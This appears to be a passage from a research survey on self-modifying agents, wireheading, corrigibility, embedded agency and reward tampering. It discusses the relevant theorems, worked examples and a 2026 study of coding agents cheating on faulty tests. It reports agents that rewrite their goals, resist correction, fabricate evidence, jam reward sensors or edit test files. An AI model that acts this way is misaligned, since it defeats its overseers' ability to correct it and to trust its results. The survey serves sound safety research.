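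$$a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})\qquad\text{or}\qquad a_t=(\check a_t,u_{t+1}).$$

To remain unchanged, an agent selects its current policy or utility function again. The definition of self-modification covers both a robot that plugs itself into a terminal to patch its code and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock, because both change what the agent will do later. It doesn't cover ordinary learning. A policy maps whole histories to actions, so a program that responds differently after more experience is still following the same policy.

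The model exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any modification at any time. The one technical limit is that the agent picks a new policy by name, such as the text of a program, and some policies have no name. They can't all have one because a policy's output includes the choice of another policy, so a set of actions that included every policy would have to be larger than itself.

Changing an agent's utility function is almost the same as changing its policy. For any policy, there is a utility function that gives 1 for following it and 0 otherwise, so an agent can adopt any behavior by adopting a suitable utility function. The two kinds of change differ only if the agent uses its future utility function to evaluate its future.

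### Three ways to value the future

Everitt and colleagues compared three value functions. Let $h_k$ be the history up to cycle $k$, and let $\gamma$ be a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that utility one cycle later counts $\gamma$ times as much. The value of an action at time $t$ is then

$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\text{hedonistic}}&=\mathbb E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_{k+1}(h_k)\Big]\\
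Q^{\text{ignorant}}&=\mathbb E_{\text{same}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]\\
Q^{\text{realistic}}&=\mathbb E_{\text{actual}}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\Big]
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathbb E_{\text{same}}$ is the expected value if the current policy kept choosing every action, even if the agent modified itself. $\mathbb E_{\text{actual}}$ is the expected value when each action comes from the policy the agent has installed by then.

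The hedonistic agent scores each future moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. The ignorant agent uses its current utility function but doesn't take into account that a modified self will make different choices. The realistic agent also uses its current utility function, and it predicts those choices correctly.

The paper's running example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. It receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its moves are legal and who wins. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

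With $\gamma=0.9$, a utility of 1 in every cycle is worth $1+0.9+0.81+\dots=1/(1-0.9)=10$. Suppose good play would earn an average of 0.6 per cycle, worth 6. An agent that rates every move equally would play badly and might earn 0.1 per cycle, worth 1. For simplicity, suppose also that the command doesn't use up a move.

| Agent | Value of leaving its goal alone | Value of setting utility to 1 | What it does |
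|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes its goal |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

### The three theorems

The theorem about hedonistic agents holds in every environment, because a policy that always sets utility to 1 has a value of $1/(1-\gamma)$ after any history, and no policy can have a higher value. Everitt and colleagues note that the theorem holds even if the agent correctly predicts its future choices. The problem is that the agent uses the new goal to evaluate the consequences of adopting that goal.

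After the agent changes its utility function, it doesn't care which moves it makes. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep receiving its new utility, and it could be hard to stop. It might also not mind being shut down. The paper doesn't work out which conditions lead to which outcome.

Yampolskiy describes a similar case involving Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Lenat would leave it running overnight and sometimes find it idle in the morning. It had changed its rules to value avoiding errors as highly as making new discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Lenat fixed this by putting the code that measured success where Eurisko couldn't modify it. Much like Omohundro, Yampolskiy expects such a barrier to work for early systems but fail for a superintelligent one.

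By the theorem about ignorant agents, the ignorant value function gives exactly the same value to two policies that act identically on the world but make different self-modifications at one point. An ignorant agent therefore doesn't seek out changes to itself, but it has no reason to avoid them, so it could wreck its own circuits by accident. Designers who treat the agent as separate from its world will typically build this kind of agent. Knowledge of self-modification isn't enough to prevent the problem, since an agent could have an accurate model of its own hardware and still choose actions with the ignorant formula.

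The positive result is a theorem about realistic agents. If the initial policy is optimal under the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later installs will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function $u_1$. In the proof, an agent that has acted optimally so far considers a successor that would act worse after some possible observation. Installing that successor would lower the agent's expected utility, because the agent gives every observation a probability above zero. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it, and the same reasoning applies to the successor it does install.

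The agent can still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code. The theorem covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a successor might behave terribly in a situation the agent will never reach.

Hibbard had proved a related result, that some optimal policy never modifies itself, as Proposition 4 of *Model-based Utility Functions*, a 2012 journal article. This leaves open what the other optimal policies do, and Hibbard dealt with ties by assuming that an agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains. His result holds for the ignorant agent in the table above, since keeping its goal is optimal, but ruining itself is optimal too. The 2016 theorem is much more useful for safety because it covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties.

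Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", because its value function is defined as the expected amount of $u_1$. Satisfying the assumptions is harder. One is that the agent knows how each action would change it, whereas a real machine would have to learn this, perhaps by making mistakes. They named this assumption as the next one to relax.

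The theorem also assumes that self-modifications affect neither utility nor observations directly, so the environment can't read the agent's code and respond to it. This rules out the Simpleton Gambit. Orseau and Ring's agents used a value function equivalent to the realistic one, yet some of them accepted a modification that destroyed their intelligence, because their environment could read their code and reward them for changing it. Omohundro's exceptions fall outside the model for much the same reason. The theorem therefore shows that a realistic agent won't undermine its own goal when the environment doesn't reward the change, but it doesn't show that the agent would refuse a large enough reward.

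The theorem also doesn't stop the chess agent from hacking the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the agent's evidence but not its goal. Omohundro described a similar case, in which a robot that is supposed to maximize a register of games won increases the number directly. He thought designers could avoid the problem by defining utility in terms of what they want to happen in the world, but this is hard to do.

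### The cost of a stable goal

The realistic agent protects $u_1$ even if $u_1$ is wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot's utility function counts boxes packed and ignores the safety of the people nearby. With a corrected function, it would pack 7 boxes an hour instead of 10. The robot judges the correction by its current function, so it sees only a loss of 3 boxes an hour and has a reason to resist the change.

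Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed to *Corrigibility* (2015), by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let its designers correct it or shut it down. Soares and his co-authors considered an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and pass the same behavior on to any successor it creates. None of the utility functions they examined met all these conditions.

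Armstrong had earlier proposed making the agent indifferent to correction. The designers could credit the robot with 3 extra boxes an hour after a correction, so that it expects the same utility either way. Yampolskiy objects that an agent could get around this indirectly or with the help of another agent. An indifferent agent also shares the ignorant agent's weakness, since a robot that doesn't care whether the button works has no reason to avoid breaking it.

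The other drawbacks that Everitt and colleagues list concern learning. If an agent's utility function changes as it learns what people want, a realistic version of the agent would rather keep its current function and stop learning. Similarly, designers might make an agent try random actions occasionally so that it explores enough, but a realistic agent may remove this behavior from its code because it believes those actions usually lower its expected utility.

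### When the world runs the agent

In all these models, something outside the world still computes the agent's choices. Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, written for the 2012 Oxford conference, removed that separation in two steps.

Orseau and Ring first let the environment store and rewrite the agent's memory as well as its code. In their delusion box paper, the environment could already rewrite the code. An outside computer still does the agent's calculations. An agent with this design could in principle predict that people will give it new sensors or better code, which AIXI can't do. The Gödel machine could manage this only in a restricted form, with a special procedure for outsiders to submit new code and proofs.

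This change also means that no reward-seeking agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any program, there is an environment that detects it and always gives it a reward of 0, while giving every other program a reward of 1.

The second step gets rid of the outside computer, so that the environment runs the agent as well as storing it. Actions and observations then disappear from the mathematics, since they are just changes in a shared memory. Let $\pi_t$ be the contents of the agent's part of that memory at time $t$, $\rho$ a model of how the world changes it, and $\gamma_t$ the weight given to time $t$. The best agent is

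$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big].$$

This equation has a single maximum, over initial programs of at most $\tilde l$ bits, whereas AIXI's has one for every cycle. The programmers make the only real choice when they write $\pi_1$, and the world determines what happens after that.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent begins as a square of cells, and its utility is 1 while a pattern called its "heart" stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is the one whose heart survives longest on average. That square may have to learn about its surroundings and dodge incoming patterns. It need not contain the utility function, and the agent may soon become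 hard to distinguish from the rest of the grid.

Their other paper at the conference, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), is about memory that the environment can alter. They found that even infinite computing power makes it hard to guarantee that a memory is trustworthy, and that in some environments only random behavior is optimal. Randomness can help, for example, when an agent must go straight at one crossing and turn at the next, but the environment erases its memory in between. The crossings look the same to the agent, so any fixed rule would make it do the same thing at both and fail. If it flips a coin at each crossing, it succeeds a quarter of the time.

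The space-time equation defines the best embedded agent but gives little help with building one. It requires a good model $\rho$ of the universe, which Orseau and Ring admit nobody has. It also leaves open how an agent should reason about itself. An embedded agent changes the world just by thinking, so to predict the effects of its actions it has to predict its own computation. Orseau and Ring score every program by what would happen if it ran and select the best, whether or not that program reasons about itself, so anyone who has to write the program still faces this problem.

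### From the AGI conferences to MIRI

MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the theory of safe advanced AI, took up this problem. Its co-founder, Yudkowsky, already had a paper at AGI-11 on why a good future requires complex values. At the 2014 conference, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*. Like a Gödel machine, their agent approves a change to itself only if it can find a proof that the change is acceptable. They showed that such an agent can easily end up trusting its successors too much or too little.

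Löb's theorem can make an agent trust its successors too little. Suppose an agent wants to install a successor that acts on whatever it can prove in the same formal system the agent uses. Before approving it, the agent would like to prove that anything the system proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system can't prove this about itself in general, so the agent may reject a successor that is obviously fine. It could approve one that uses a weaker system, but then each generation could prove less than the last.

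If the designers avoid this by letting the agent trust its successors too freely, it may put off its work forever. For example, it might have to press a button at some point, but be free to choose when. It reasons that its successor will make sure the button gets pressed, so it can safely wait. Each successor reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent doesn't face either problem, because their model assumes it knows what its successors will do.

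A year later Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor extended this work to AIXI in a paper on reflective variants of it. AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so its hypotheses include no world that contains another AIXI. The paper gives the agent access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Such a program could ask the oracle what it is about to output and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction in this case by answering at random, so that the program outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and neither answer is more likely to be right. An agent with such an oracle can reason about others as powerful as itself, though nobody can build the oracle.

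MIRI, in turn, influenced Hutter's group. The 2016 paper on self-modification grew out of a MIRIx workshop, part of a program in which MIRI supported local groups working on its research problems.

MIRI later grouped many of these questions under the name "embedded agency". *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent called Emmy, who is smaller than the world she lives in and can't store even one complete hypothesis about it, so she can't learn by eliminating hypotheses as AIXI does. She can improve herself, but she needs a way to be sure that the changes help and leave her goals intact. Omohundro raised this question in 2008, and it is harder for Emmy because she can't work out all the consequences of a change before she makes it.

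Work on AIXI has continued alongside this agenda. Cole Wyeth has compared self-reflective versions of AIXI that use reflective oracles with "joint AIXI", which predicts its own actions as well as its observations. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove some of the failures that people had long attributed to AIXI as an embedded agent. Other recent work on embedding comes from the study of several agents learning together. To predict another agent that is forming beliefs about it, an agent has to model itself as part of the environment, even if nobody modifies its code.

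## Learning a goal from a reward signal that can be corrupted

An agent with a stable goal can still fake the evidence that it has reached that goal, as the chess agent could by hacking the game program. Daniel Dewey and Bill Hibbard proposed remedies in 2011 and 2012. Hibbard changed what the agent scores, and Dewey had the agent learn the right score from evidence.

### Scoring the world instead of the input

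Hibbard's agent first learns a model of its environment from its history $h$. The model has internal states, such as which parts of a floor are dirty, and a sequence of these states, $z$, is one account of what has really been happening. The agent's utility is

$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u_0(h,z),$$

where $P(z\mid h)$ is the probability of that account and $u_0$ is the score the designers give it.

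A cleaning robot that scores its camera input can get full marks by holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of the camera. Under Hibbard's formula, the history includes the robot's own action, so the most probable explanations of that history are ones in which the floor behind the photograph is still dirty, and the score is low. Hibbard adds in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* that such an agent has a reason to keep observing, because it can raise its utility by estimating the state of the world more precisely. This reason disappears in a deterministic world once the agent has learned the model and can predict everything without observing.

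The method needs an accurate model. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading, such as misjudging what its actions will do.

The bigger weakness is that someone has to write $u_0$. Everitt and Hutter point out in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that this is hard for a vague goal such as making people happy. It is harder if the agent's model is a neural network, because the designers may not know which of its numbers represent a happy person. Scoring the state of the world also isn't enough by itself, because that state includes the reward sensor, and an agent whose utility function reads the sensor would rig the sensor.

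### Learning what to score

Dewey's "Learning What to Value" avoids writing the score by hand. The agent considers many utility functions $U$ and treats its history as evidence about which one is right. The value of an action is

$$V(a)=\sum_h P(h\mid a)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h),$$

where $h$ is now a complete possible history, including the future. The agent judges each future by what it would believe about the right utility function if that future happened.

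The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why this matters with the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich but doesn't know whether the customer is at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, a correct delivery is worth 1, and checking subtracts 0.1. Under the drone's present mixture of goals, delivering to either place is worth 0.5, so checking is a waste, but under the goal it will have after checking, checking and then delivering is worth 0.9.

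But an agent of this kind may still manipulate its evidence. The inner sum in Dewey's formula is a single fixed function of the history, so whether the agent does this depends on the rule $P(U\mid h)$, which the designers must supply. If this rule is consistent with the agent's own predictions, no action can change what the agent expects to believe, on average, about the right utility function. Otherwise, the agent can gain by steering the evidence. For example, the rule might treat whatever people say they want as evidence, even if the agent has influenced them. One test, proposed in the post, is whether the agent would press a magic button that rewrites human brains.

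Hibbard ran into the same problem when he designed an agent that learns people's values and tries to satisfy them. The agent would be motivated to change those values to ones that are easier to satisfy. His solution was to judge the future by the values people had when the agent was created.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, traced the problem to a difference between learning values and learning facts. An agent learning new values already has some, and its existing values affect whether it wants to learn. He proposed a principle called conservation of expected ethics, which Everitt and Hutter adapted for their agent.

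### Value reinforcement learning

Everitt and Hutter wanted an agent that people could control with rewards, but which would treat those rewards as evidence about a utility function. They studied the simplest case, in which the agent takes one action and receives one reward:

$$a\;\to\;s\;\to\;\check r=u^*(s)\;\to\;r=d_s(\check r)$$

The action $a$ leads to a state $s$. A person or program with the true utility function $u^*$ looks at the state and issues the true reward $\check r$, but the agent sees only the observed reward $r$. The state includes a function $d_s$, which represents any tampering between the true reward and the observed one. It changes nothing if the sensor works, and turns every true reward into 1 if the agent has jammed the sensor at 1.

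The agent has two sets of beliefs:

- $B$ covers what will happen. $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that an action leads to a state, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will then report $r$.
- $C$ covers what people want. $C(u)$ is the probability that $u$ is the true utility function. It implies a second prediction about reward, $C(r\mid s)$, which is the total probability of the utility functions that give the state $s$ a utility of $r$.

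The two predictions agree when the sensor works. If the agent has jammed the sensor at 1, $B$ predicts a reward of 1 with certainty, but $C$ does so only if every candidate utility function gives that state a utility of 1.

After observing a reward, the agent rules out every utility function that would have given a different one. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief, and the value of an action is the utility the agent expects after updating:

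$$C(u\mid s,r)=\begin{cases}C(u)/C(r\mid s)&\text{if }u(s)=r\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad V(a)=\sum_{u,s,r}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)\,B(s\mid a).$$

The unconstrained agent still wireheads whenever an ordinary reward-seeker would. Every utility function that remains possible after the update gives the state a utility of exactly $r$, so $V(a)$ is just the expected observed reward.

Everitt and Hutter's solution is to limit the agent to "consistency-preserving" actions. An action qualifies if, for every state it might lead to and every reward $r$,

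$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s).$$

The agent may take an action only if the reward it expects to see matches the reward it thinks people would give. To enforce this, the designers only need to be able to query the agent's beliefs. They don't have to list the ways it could tamper with a sensor, or work out from its internal states whether it has tampered with one.

The no-wireheading theorem follows in two steps. A utility function $u$ survives the update only if the observed reward is $r=u(s)$. The agent expects that reward with probability $B(r\mid s)$, so its average belief in $u$ after the update is

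$$B(r\mid s)\times\frac{C(u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

The two probabilities of the reward cancel because they are equal for any permitted action. Substituting this into the value formula leaves

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward has disappeared, so the agent gains nothing by making the sensor report a higher number.

The agent can still learn from the particular reward it receives, because the first step shows only that an action can't shift its beliefs on average. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look shouldn't make anyone more confident that there is milk, but seeing some should. A deluded agent is like someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes.

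A simpler agent would maximize the last formula directly, using its current beliefs about $u$. Over a longer life, though, its goal would change each time it learned something, so it would prefer to stop learning, as the realistic agent does. The constrained agent avoids this because its value function still refers to its future beliefs.

### Losing at chess on purpose

In the paper's worked example, a chess agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and it can also set its sensor in any way. Of the two candidate utility functions, the true one treats losing as bad and the other treats it as good.

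| Outcome | Utility under $u_1$ (belief 2/3) | Utility under $u_2$ (belief 1/3) | Value to the constrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss | −1 | 1 | −1/3 |

The unconstrained agent loses on purpose and makes the sensor always read 1. Only $u_2$ gives a lost game a utility of 1, so the agent would become certain that $u_2$ is correct and that losing is good. It values this plan at 1 and honest play at 0. The agent fabricates evidence for the less likely goal because that goal is easier to satisfy.

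The constrained agent can't choose this plan, because a reward of 1 has probability 1 under $B$ but only 1/3 under $C$. It values a loss at 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter also tested the idea in a toy model with 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor modes. The sensor could work normally, flip the sign of the reward, or stick at the worst or best of seven reward levels, from −3 to 3. The model included 10 candidate utility functions. The ordinary reward-seeking agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out $C$ accurately from two states it knew were free of delusion. Under most settings of the model, its constraint then allowed it to enter only states with a working sensor.

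This small test fits the theorem's assumptions, which are restrictive. The proof covers one action and one reward. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree exactly whenever the sensor works, and nobody knows how much error the result can tolerate. Designers could derive $C$ from $B$, as in the toy model, if they can find enough states with a reliable sensor and a short enough list of utility functions. The list would also need to exclude, or give very little weight to, the function that simply reads the sensor, because that function fits every observation, including deluded ones.

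The theorem also does not rule out accidental delusion. In the neutral position, the agent may jam its sensor at 0, since both utility functions predict a reward of 0. (The paper says that this delusion is also permitted after a loss, which seems to be a slip, because neither function predicts 0 there.) Everitt and Hutter assume that a sensor goes wrong only if the agent deliberately interferes with it. Without that assumption, an agent could learn the wrong goal from a faulty sensor that it had not deliberately corrupted.

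### When some rewards are simply wrong

Everitt dropped this assumption a year later in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). He had won a student prize at AGI-11 while at Stockholm University, and by 2016 he was working with Hutter at the Australian National University. His co-authors on the paper included Victoria Krakovna, Shane Legg and Laurent Orseau, all at DeepMind. Orseau had helped invent the delusion box six years earlier.

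In their model, each state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and the two may differ for any reason. One of their examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They measure an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start would.

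Their first theorem is an impossibility result: if any true reward function and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot might suspect the reward for the shower and bake cakes instead, but the reward for cakes could be the corrupt one, and the robot can't tell which from anything it observes.

They then made the problem easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, that many states have high true reward, and that the agent can never get trapped. Even so, in some classes of environments an ordinary reward-seeker loses nearly all the available reward in the worst case, and so does an agent that tries to maximize true reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence. With 25 states, both can lose 0.96 of a possible 1 per cycle. The second agent fails because it can't find out which states are corrupt.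 It settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and a corrupt state may be producing that observation. This weakens the case for value reinforcement learning, because treating reward as evidence helps only if the agent can check the evidence.

One remedy is to let the agent learn about a state while it is in another state, which Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, at most one is corrupt, and the agent observes from both that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. These values must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt. An ordinary agent sees each state's reward only from inside that state, so if it observed the same 0 and 1, the true rewards could also be 0 and 0, or 1 and 1.

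If at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the reward of any state that it can observe from more than $2q$ states, since the correct reports will outnumber the corrupt ones. One state known to be safe also suffices, such as a laboratory where a person carefully evaluates a robot's actions. Stories about human values could also work, because an agent can hear them in many places. Inferring goals from human actions is less reliable, since those actions mostly provide information about nearby states. The argument applies best to faulty sensors, because an evaluator with a systematic bias will give the agent the same wrong answer everywhere.

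The other remedy is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed. The agent finds the states whose observed reward is above some threshold and picks one at random instead of the highest. If good states greatly outnumber corrupt ones, it will probably pick a good one. Under the easier assumptions, with at most one state in a thousand corrupt, the agent loses at most about 0.06 per cycle.

An experiment tested this on a small grid with several goal squares, each worth 0.9, and one corrupt square that appeared to be worth 1 but was really worth 0. Each agent ran 100 times for a million cycles.

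| Agent | Average observed reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, a standard method | 0.924 | 0.009 |
| Softmax, a more random version | 0.657 | 0.111 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.915 | 0.765 |

The quantilising agent's true reward varied widely between runs, because an agent that happens to pick the corrupt square stays there. The method also depends on good states being common, so it would do badly on a task with one rare solution and many ways to cheat.

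### From wireheading to reward tampering

By then wireheading had reached mainstream machine learning. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley listed "reward hacking" among five research problems and described it as a generalization of wireheading. They wanted problems that researchers could test on existing systems. They proposed more realistic versions of the delusion box, such as a physics simulation in which an agent could bend the light around itself to distort what it saw.

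*Concrete Problems* grouped together failures with quite different causes. A cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain. The reward is measured correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. A game-playing agent that alters the sensor counting its score has interfered with the measurement. The paper used "wireheading" only for cases like the second, which it described as especially hard to prevent.

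*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) explains why the distinction matters in practice. Designers can deal with a badly specified task by writing a better specification, but that doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the resulting reward. They then need a system in which the agent can't control its own reward signal.

Everitt and Hutter, both at DeepMind by then, and their colleagues analysed only the second kind of failure in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The paper divides tampering into changing the reward function and changing the information that function receives, as the delusion box does. It uses causal diagrams to analyse an agent's incentives. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a causal chain runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. The diagrams can therefore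 rule out an incentive, but they can't prove that one exists.

The main example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the reward function, and the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares.

| Agent | How it judges the future | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | By the reward function in place at each moment | Makes both objects rewarding and collects both |
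| Considers later changes | By its current reward function, knowing that a correction would change its later choices | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Ignores later changes | By its current reward function, as if no correction would affect its later choices | Lets the correction happen and collects diamonds |
| Direct learner | By the user's real preferences, which it has to infer | Goes straight to the user, then collects diamonds |

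The second agent is the "realistic" agent from the 2016 work on self-modification, and it protects its goal even if that goal is mistaken. The third closely resembles the "ignorant" agent, which is indifferent to being changed. That indifference is an advantage here because it lets the user correct the mistake.

The direct learner seems to be the best of the four, but it has the same weakness as Dewey's agent. It never observes the true reward, so the designers must specify how the user's behavior relates to what the user wants, and the agent can't tell from its data if they got this wrong. It also has an incentive to get more information, possibly by interrogating the user by force. As in the 2016 theorem, the analysis assumes that the environment doesn't read the reward function and respond to it.

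DeepMind also released a software version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid in a public set of safety tests, and its REALab framework for experiments on tampering builds on the 2017 model of corrupt rewards.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

The work on tampering mostly assumes an agent that, like AIXI, tries to maximize reward. In a 2022 essay, "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target", Alex Turner argued that a system trained by reinforcement learning need not want reward. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. A robot rewarded for cleaning might come to care about clean floors, or about something else that went along with reward in training. If it never rigged its sensor during training, reward never strengthened that behavior. If it cared about clean floors and understood what rigging the sensor would do, it might even avoid doing so, because the floors would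 stay dirty. Hibbard had made a similar point in 2013, when he explained that he doesn't take methamphetamine because addiction would stop him from caring about his health and his wife.

Turner's objection doesn't refute the theorems, but it limits what they imply about trained systems. It also doesn't show that such systems are safe. A capable system might learn that aiming for a high score from the grader is a good general strategy. Training also strengthens any cheat that the system stumbles on and gets rewarded for, so evidence of reward hacking doesn't refute Turner unless it shows that the system was pursuing the reward itself.

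*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) illustrates the difficulty. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Among agents based on one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when they could see a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted.

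Most of the dispute is about what the agents wanted. Their weights were fixed, so no reward was training them during the experiment. They may have wanted to pass the check, which is close to wanting reward. But in another experiment an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. An agent that cared only about acceptance would have had little reason to cheat there. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission, and that any cheat, even a rejected one, shows the agent a method that works. Both explanations are compatible with Turner's view that training instills habits rather than a desire for reward.

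The study also counts two kinds of cheating together. Code that recognizes the faulty test's input and returns the expected wrong answer exploits a bad specification. Editing the test file is tampering, because it changes the measurement. Neither is inevitable in a trained system. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.
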